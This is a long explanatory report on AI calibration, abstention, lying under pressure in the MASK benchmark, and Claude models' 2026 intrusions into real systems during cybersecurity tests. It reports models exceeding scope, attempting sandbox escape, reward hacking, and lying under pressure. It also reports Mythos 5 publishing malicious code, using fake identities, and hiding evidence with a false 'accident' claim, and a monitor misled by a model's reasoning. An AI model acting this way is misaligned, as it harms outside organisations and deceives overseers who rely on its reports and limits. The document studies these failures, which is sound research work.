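Penalties can only help a model that has some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. To measure this, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

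Suppose an AI system in a hospital answers 10,000 questions about treatment:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,000 | 1,220 | 61% | 1 point |
| 80% | 3,000 | 2,370 | 79% | 1 point |
| 95% | 4,900 | 4,655 | 95% | 0 points |
| 99% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 29 points |

The system was wrong in 30 of the 100 cases where it assigned 99% confidence, when it should have been wrong in about one. Its expected calibration error is still only 0.8 percentage points, because that figure averages over all cases. If the hospital lets the system act without a doctor's approval only at 99% confidence, the average is almost useless for judging the decisions that nobody checks.

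A system can also be overconfident on one topic even when its accuracy across a larger group of answers matches its confidence. Suppose 100 of the 4,900 answers given with 95% confidence concern a rare drug reaction, and the system gets only 60 of those right. It gets 4,595 of the other 4,800 right, so its accuracy across the whole group is still exactly 95%. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the system would answer all 100 questions about the reaction, because its 95% confidence is above the 90% threshold. Its average score on them would be −3.

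The hospital could find this problem by sorting the answers by subject as well as by confidence, if it thought of the right subject and had enough cases. The number of cases matters because one error in three could easily be chance, while 40 in 100 would stand out.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence helps find errors, either. The system described earlier that gave 70% confidence to all 1,000 of its answers was perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gave no clue to which 300 were wrong. Researchers use a separate measure, AUROC, for how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

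### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains the best-known early comparison of a model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, which here means training that rewards the answers people prefer. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, but its confidence matched its accuracy less well after this training. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single setting, the *temperature*.

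Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its top options. Raising it spreads probability more evenly, so the top option might fall from 95% to 80% but still rank first. If raising the temperature fixes a model's calibration, training probably made the model overconfident without much changing its ability to tell strong answers from weak ones.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It compared successive training stages of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. Training on preferences between answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in all four models, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. After Moon adjusted the temperature, the difference in calibration error before and after this training almost disappeared, and AUROC hardly changed.

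This suggests that preference training doesn't have to destroy a model's information about its own reliability. The repair is less useful to an ordinary user, who sees a fluent paragraph rather than probabilities and may read fluency as confidence. Asking the model for a number may not help much either, because the confidence that Moon's models stated in words was nearly always close to the maximum. Moon's four models are closely related, so they give limited evidence about larger models with different training.

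### Whether current models hold back

Several studies from 2026 found that models are more likely to abstain when they are wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined 1,000 trials with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. After a temperature adjustment, the model's confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as question difficulty or other surface features. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 235B Think, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-OSS-120B). On each of four question sets, every model abstained more often when its first answer had been wrong than when it had been right.

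The reasoning models still answered many questions on which they should have abstained. In the hardest of the sixteen model and question-set pairings, only 7% of first answers were right. No model abstained on more than 46% of any set, so the model in that pairing must have gone on to answer more than half of the questions.

To act safely, a model also has to adjust its caution to the stakes. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough to keep their scores above zero. Moon's smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Moon gave them the same kind of scoring rule, with and without an extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points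 with the line and by 5.5 points without it, when abstention should have risen or stayed the same.

These models were mostly reacting to the wording, so an evaluator who saw only the 91% would wrongly think they were very cautious. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this comparison. But when they had to decide whether to answer questions themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

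Moon then used a separate program to apply the threshold. The program asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the probability was below the threshold. On questions of the same kind, a threshold of 0.5 let through 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. A threshold of 0.9 let through 4%, and 89% of those were right.

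The method became unreliable when the questions changed. Moon set up the conversion using TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the program let through 29% of answers and scored worse than if it had abstained on everything. When Moon set it up on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, it was too cautious. A system that moves from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones faces the harmful shift, toward overconfidence, and may get no warning that its confidence has become less reliable.

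Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, it abstained on 99% of questions, but it answered more than 90% of them when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words". The same training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure may be specific to OLMo 3 or to the method.

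*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that retraining models to admit ignorance can generalise poorly and make them too conservative. Its method leaves the model unchanged and uses a statistical rule to decide which answers to release, with a guarantee on how often those answers are right. In the experiments, 75% of released answers were correct. That may be good enough for a trivia app, but if a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 9, the released answers would average −1.5 points each.

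### Lying when the model has the right answer

*The MASK Benchmark* measures honesty separately from accuracy by comparing models' answers about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a factual claim, the true answer, neutral questions about the claim and a *pressure prompt*, which gives the model a reason to say something false. The prompt might be a request for a press statement that would sound better with an invented statistic, or an instruction to stand by a falsehood the model has already told.

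The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A second language model then identifies what the first one claimed under pressure, and a program records a lie if the claim contradicts the belief. If the answers to the neutral question disagree, the researchers record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie.

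By this test, DeepSeek-V3 would have had no belief about Kalai's birthday, since it gave three different dates. Its answers were guesses presented as facts, rather than lies or sincere false beliefs. A misconception that the model repeats every time would count as a belief, and stating it would be an honest error in the full sense.

Under pressure, most of the 30 models in the study lied often. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models also gave evasive answers, so none stated its belief openly in more than 46% of examples. These figures depend on an automated judge, which agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its replies matched the benchmark's label 83.6% of the time.

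Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs, but they weren't more honest. The researchers ranked 27 models by training compute, accuracy and honesty. On a scale from −1 to 1, compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. They attribute the differences in honesty mainly to developers' design choices and fine-tuning, so the negative correlation doesn't show that scale itself makes models lie. Still, developers can't cite a model's better factual knowledge as evidence that it is honest.

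A short instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Meta's Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percentage points, and a method that adjusts a model's internal activity raised it by 6.6. For the larger Llama-2-13B, the gains were 8.8 and 13.1 points. Neither method could correct a false belief, because both change only what a model says about the beliefs it already has.

Later results complicate the finding about scale. *Smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from the benchmark's public leaderboard that more capable models now lie less, although it describes the correlation as not very strong. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking reached a non-lying rate of 95%, which leaves little room for the benchmark to distinguish between the best models. The post also suggests that sufficiently capable models might recognise fictional scenarios and pretend to be honest.

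It also objects to the scoring. The leaderboard reports the share of examples in which a model did not lie, including evasive answers and cases where the model had no consistent belief. A model that dodged every question would score 100%. The 95% figure therefore shows that Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking rarely contradicted its own beliefs, but not how often it stated them or how many were true.

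## The Claude intrusions of 2026: false belief or biased reasoning

In 2026, Anthropic's AI models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first attributed the intrusions to a false belief, which would make them honest errors. Six weeks later, after experimenting on the models, it concluded that their reasoning was biased.

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Developers use them to learn how capable a model is before releasing it, so Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public products. A partner company, Irregular, built the exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but they didn't list which systems it could attack. Because of a misconfiguration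 that neither company had noticed, the models did have internet access. In each run, one copy of a model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

By September, Anthropic had identified four incidents:

| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
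| Internal research model | Lost contact with its assigned target, broke into another organisation's system, and later stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and changed user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, failed to quit, then broke into an outside system and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

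### The first diagnosis

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. It covers three of the incidents because Anthropic had not yet found the one involving Opus 4.6.

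According to the post, the models followed their instructions while holding a false belief about where they were. Exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that a model had left the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

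Some facts in the post already fitted this explanation badly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but never stopped because of it. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 went further than the company wanted, whatever the model believed.

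### The reassessment

Anthropic's first search missed a set of test records that included the January incident with Opus 4.6. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks, but Anthropic's own staff ran most of the experiments relevant to what the models believed.

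On 9 September, Anthropic published a new assessment covering four incidents and seven runs. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It now diagnosed two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, which means reading evidence selectively to support what one is already doing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

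Experiments can help separate these explanations. If a model attacks a company only because it thinks the company is simulated, good evidence that the company is real should stop it. If it wants to do harm for its own sake, the evidence will make little difference, and it won't quit when given the chance. A model with biased reasoning will accept the evidence only when it can't find a way to explain it away.

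### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. They showed each result that the model's software tools had returned during the run, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly said so only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

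Part of this gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and a model that has read it should start out doubting that the internet is real. But that doubt should shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should then think there is about a 71% chance that the internet is real. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and saw far more than five such signs.

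The calculation assumes that the evidence would look different in a simulation, and Mythos 5 avoided that assumption by imagining a more realistic simulation. When it came across a number of real websites, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". A perfect copy of the internet would look like the real one, so a model that takes this possibility seriously enough can explain almost any evidence as part of a simulation. Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests to find out whether it was in a simulation or on the real internet.

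The researchers also paused replays of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package. The evidence had not weakened, but the model had taken more actions that depended on the internet being fake. The figure later rose to about 40% after the model replaced its long history with a short summary to save space, which suggests that the history was affecting its answers.

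The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see, compared with 13% otherwise. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%). Anthropic considers both effects small.

In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. They challenged it the same way in other cases where it had admitted that it might do real harm. In 56% of those cases, it fell back on being certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back its plan in only 7%.

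Even a sincere belief that the risk was 5% would not have justified the attack. By the calculation used earlier for the reservoir, a 5% risk of disaster is worth taking only if the possible loss is less than 19 times the gain. Here the gain was a flag in an exercise, and the possible loss was an attack on strangers' computers. Anthropic treats recklessness as a separate fault because a model can be reckless even when its beliefs are perfectly calibrated.

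### Changing what the model saw

In *resampling*, researchers rerun a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing what it has seen. Anthropic used this to test whether Mythos 5's stated belief was driving its behaviour. Just before the point where the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. In one rerun it said it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

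This is strong evidence against a plain false belief, but the experiment doesn't show how much the model's belief changed. A model that says a target "might be real" may have raised its estimate from 1% to 20% or from 1% to 90%. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model dropped its original route in every rerun, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So Mythos 5 did care to some extent whether its target was real, but it took a flat statement for that concern to change its behavior.

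A reminder of the rules worked in a similar way. The researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between reading it and reaching a harmful step:

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the text the model was working from. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. For an overseer, a model's obedience just after a warning is therefore weak evidence of what it will do a few steps later.

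### A model that took the way out

The research model tried much harder than Mythos 5 to find out where it was. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It then reasoned at length about whether this internet was real. The evidence was mixed. For example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back faster than seemed possible. The model concluded that this internet was a replica.

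Anthropic repeated the out-of-context test on this part of the run. Separate copies of the research model interpreted 66% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the model in the original run. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence, it interpreted the evidence correctly and left the real systems alone, but it always began searching for another target that might be simulated.

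The model seemed to be looking for a way to finish. In another experiment, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. It quit within four turns in every rerun that started from the point where its target disappeared, and within 10 turns in 40% of reruns that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. A model with a hidden goal of attacking outside organisations would have had no reason to accept the offer.

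The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be partly luck. When the researchers reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every further 10 actions, it would probably have stopped within about 130 actions. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

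The model could describe its own bias quite well. When the researchers pointed out that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one, it admitted at least some bias every time, and fully admitted it in 60% of answers. In 225 of 300 answers to another question, it said it would not go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real. It continued the task after 210 of those 225 answers, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

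### A real target and an assumed permission

Opus 4.7 correctly believed that its target was a real operating company. When asked follow-up questions during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. Its main theory was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, because the names matched and it could reach the company's website from the exercise.

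More evidence that the company was real made little difference. When Anthropic reran the model with a domain registration record showing that the business was years old, the model acted against the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading data rather than altering it or trying to get past security. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

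This looks more like an honest error than the Mythos 5 case does, because correcting the relevant belief mostly corrected the behaviour. The model's fault was that it hardly ever examined the belief. It questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. Before it started, it could have asked itself who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. When the researchers asked it these questions, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

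The early version of Opus 4.6 was similar. It never described its surroundings as a simulation, but 87% of its reasoning steps treated the systems it attacked as connected with the exercise, and it never asked in any of them whether it had permission. It had also tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it. In the CBS News report *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said the incident showed a model "fundamentally confused about what is happening". That reading suits the Opus 4.6 incident better than the Mythos 5 one, though only a single preliminary assessment supports it.

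### How far the methods can be trusted

All these methods have weaknesses, which Anthropic describes. Its main method was to read the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before acting, but models don't write down everything that influences them. Answers to follow-up questions depend on how the questions are worded. A model asked "What's going on?" often answers differently from one asked "Are you connected to the real internet?"

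Resampling is useful for studying bias because it doesn't depend on self-reports. But the edited records can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and they usually contain harmful actions the model has already taken. Some of the misbehaviour in reruns may be the model continuing that earlier behaviour. Anthropic also relied on language models to classify most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than single percentages.

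The researchers also examined the models' internal activity, using a tool that turns it into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing of the kind. This might mean the model had doubts it didn't express. However, the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

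Of the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless, the tool also described 4% as rationalisations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". That too has an innocent explanation, since the model was writing out reasons for continuing and the tool may only have been describing the text.

Anthropic says that it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience with them. But its mistake in July was relying on the models' statements. The out-of-context tests and the resampling are better evidence for the conclusion about bias, because they compare a model's statements with its statements or actions under other conditions.

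### The British tests

In the four incidents, the instructions had given the models a false statement about the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests between 25 and 28 July without such a statement. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI made 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

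In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's developers to accept it. When another user exposed this, the model rewrote the code's history to remove evidence and claimed it had included the malicious part by accident, The Record reports. Because the model passed off a deliberate act as an honest error, an innocent explanation is hard to accept at face value.

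The deception doesn't show what Mythos 5 believed, because deceiving a simulated developer might be legitimate in an exercise. In August, AISI's researchers were still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI then tested this directly by giving Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far and either letting it continue or asking whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often when AISI edited the summary to say the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In some cases it agreed the attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

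AISI called this "motivated reasoning". The model's mistaken justifications always treated real targets as simulated, which favoured continuing. We would expect this pattern from bias, but a model that already strongly expected to be in a simulation would make the same errors.

These results are more worrying than Anthropic's, in which a plain statement was enough to end the original plan. The position of the statement may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put it in the latest result the model had seen, while AISI put it in a summary of past work. Reminders of scope also became much less effective within three turns. In any case, an overseer can't assume that a clear statement of the facts will stop Mythos 5.

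Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports Anthropic's finding that, in replays from the same point in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

### Newer models and the effect of training

To see whether the problem persisted, Anthropic built simulated tests and ran eight models through them. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving someone. The other test used ordinary software tasks that a model could complete only by getting outside its *sandbox*, the isolated environment it runs in.

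| Model | Severely harmful act in the flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic stresses that its most recent models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. But in the flag exercise, both had higher rates than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the figures show that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, not that each generation improves. The sandbox test, in which Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5, gives better evidence of progress.

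The absolute rates may be too high, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Simulated tests also can't easily avoid being recognised as tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake. If the auditor's messages revealed this, the harmful acts are less alarming than they look. But a model that recognises a test may also behave better because of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

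Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Such episodes became less common as training went on, which suggests that training did not reward them overall. But a model trained on many simulated tasks may still assume it is in a simulation after training ends.

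Anthropic does blame its own decision to leave some training tasks it had prepared out of the final version of Mythos 5. The tasks were impossible to complete and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a version trained with a wider set of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

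Biased reasoning can't be the only cause, however. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on a similar measure but did severe harm about a quarter as often in the flag exercise. A model that reasons its way to a convenient belief will do more damage if it is also more persistent or more willing to take risks.

### Neither a plain mistake nor a hidden goal

A driver who is late for a wedding comes to a "road closed" sign and decides that the road crew forgot to take it away. She would have believed the sign if she weren't in a hurry. Her wish to get to the wedding has changed what she believes about the road, but she isn't lying to her passengers and doesn't want to drive into a hole.

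Something similar seems to have happened to Mythos 5 and the research model. As far as anyone can tell, they were trying to finish the task their overseers had set. Though harmless in itself, this motive affected how they read the evidence. The resulting belief was false and may have been sincere, but it wasn't a plain honest error, because the models didn't lack information or the skill to weigh it. Copies of the same models read the same evidence correctly when nothing depended on the answer. For the same reason, the case fits poorly with Google DeepMind's definition of a mistake as harm that a system doesn't know it will cause.

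The cause of an error affects which fix will work. An overseer can correct the hotel assistant from the start of this report by giving it a new map, but Mythos 5 would probably have found a reason to distrust the map. A hidden goal would require changing what the system is trying to do, although the research model was already willing to give up once it was allowed to fail. The more promising fix for biased reasoning is to remove the pressure behind it, by making it acceptable to stop, and to have someone else check the conclusion.

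The checker has to look at more than the model's explanation. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 run, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A model that believes its own mistaken reasoning can easily mislead others without intending to.

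Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, instead blames faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. The faulty isolation explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 went on attacking a company it knew to be real, or why Mythos 5 carried on when researchers showed it better evidence.

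The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face is a clearer case of misalignment. METR investigated it and found that agents had recognised they were out of scope. Better information would not have stopped those agents, since they already had the belief that should have stopped them. Anthropic pointed out in July that OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while the Claude models had gone through a connection that somebody had left open.

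Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with instructions that ruled out the kind of exploit the attack required. None of the eight Claude models in the table carried out the attack. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by means the designers didn't intend. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

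## How honest errors multiply

In each run of the Claude intrusions, one copy of a model worked alone, and the damage reached only a few organisations. A sincere mistake can do much more harm if a model makes it every time, if many models make it at once, or if the process of selecting among many plans or decision-makers tends to favour it.

### Random and consistent error

Suppose the water behind a dam is 100 metres deep, and engineers are testing three gauges. Statisticians often measure how wrong an instrument is by taking the distance between each reading and the truth, squaring it, and averaging the results. This average splits into two parts:

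error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the gap between the instrument's average reading and the truth. *Variance* measures how widely the readings scatter around their own average.

| Gauge | Readings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 or 103, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| B | Always 103 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| C | 102 or 104, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |

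Gauges A and B are equally inaccurate, but the engineers can fix A's error by averaging many readings. If they average 1,000 readings from B, they will only become more confident that the water is 103 metres deep.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models and uses the term *error incoherence* for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The idea goes back to a co-author, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who pointed out that many fears about superintelligent AI assume it will pursue a single goal consistently. People are intelligent and still behave inconsistently, so an AI system might also fail by pursuing no stable goal. In the 2026 paper's example, an AI system means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. That would be an honest error, because the system wanted to keep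 the plant running.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), SWE-Bench (repairing real software) and a set of questions about safety-related attitudes. The researchers had each model attempt the same task repeatedly, then measured how much its results varied and how far their average was from the correct result.

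On every task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split 30 attempts per question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. When the researchers instead raised the setting that controls how long a model reasons, errors usually became slightly more consistent.

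This comparison still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered errors. For some questions, short arguments may be able to make only one answer plausible, while long arguments can make several plausible. The answers from longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, regardless of the model.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, because bias shrank faster than variance as the models grew. Small models trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface showed a similar pattern. As these models got larger, they improved faster at identifying the right destination than at reaching it reliably.

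Averaging reduced the scatter, as it would for gauge A. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9, averaging nine answers cuts its error from 10 to 2, but no amount of averaging can bring it below 1. The method is also of little use to an agent that acts in the world, since it can't average the results of an action such as opening a dam's gates.

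### What a consistent error reveals about motive

Consistent errors don't require a wrong goal, though Hägele and colleagues compare them to the classic case of a misaligned system that pursues one, and compare scattered errors to industrial accidents. Gauge B errs consistently because its zero mark is in the wrong place. A language model's learned misconceptions also count as pure bias, even if the model is trying to answer correctly. Many of the consistent errors on GPQA and MMLU probably come from such misconceptions, since a model has no obvious reason to answer a chemistry question incorrectly on purpose.

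A more serious example is the Claude research model, which reached the wrong conclusion about the internet in 75% of replays. If a wrong conclusion scores 1 and a right one 0, the mean squared error is 0.75, made up of a squared bias of 0.75², or about 0.56, and a variance of about 0.19. Three-quarters of the error is therefore bias, although the model showed no sign of a hidden goal.

Scattered errors can be just as misleading about motive. Suppose a system with a bad aim sabotages one task in a hundred, chosen at random, and does the rest perfectly. On the same scale, its error is 0.01, of which 0.0001 is squared bias and 0.0099 is variance. Its error incoherence is 99%, so the deliberate sabotage would look accidental.

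In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong contributor RobertM argues that the small models in the mathematical surface experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. RobertM also objects that the paper's measure of incoherence leaves out how often a system fails. By that measure, a system that almost never errs is highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. RobertM adds that the paper more or less assumes that systems do not hide their aims.

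RobertM also thought the researchers had overstated the effect of size, because in most of their experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. A respondent from the paper's side accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. In the later version of their own summary, the researchers use the term "error incoherence", call its relationship with intelligence inconsistent, and describe the result about long tasks as the most robust.

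The bias and variance formula is more useful for choosing a remedy than for diagnosing a motive. Repeating a task exposes errors that vary between attempts, whatever their cause, but an overseer needs another source of information to catch a stable false belief.

### When different models make the same mistake

A second model, built by another company, could provide that other source if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. The mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that when each judge in a group is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. Fifteen independent models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly would produce a correct majority 99.6% of the time.

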